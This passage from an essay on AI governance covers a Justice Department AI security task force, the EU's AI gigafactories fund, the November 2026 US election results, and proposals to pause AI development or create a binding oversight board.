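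The government has also begun to address security without merging companies. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes a task force that the Justice Department set up in November 2026 to protect American AI from compromise and from misuse by foreign actors and fraudsters. This is a small step towards the alternative that Hadshar and Davidson prefer, in which government helps several companies protect themselves, though a task force of prosecutors is better suited to punishing thieves than to securing data centres.

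In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The centres would serve many companies and researchers rather than a single AGI project. Users would share expensive equipment, as they do at CERN, but no one would centrally control what they build with it.

American policy could change after the November 2026 elections. Novak reports that Democrats won at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and at least 252 of 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A ban would rule out a national AGI project as well as private ones, at least if the project aimed at superintelligence. Congress could also create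 a legally binding Board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. But if Trump vetoed either bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him, or up to 67 senators and 290 representatives.
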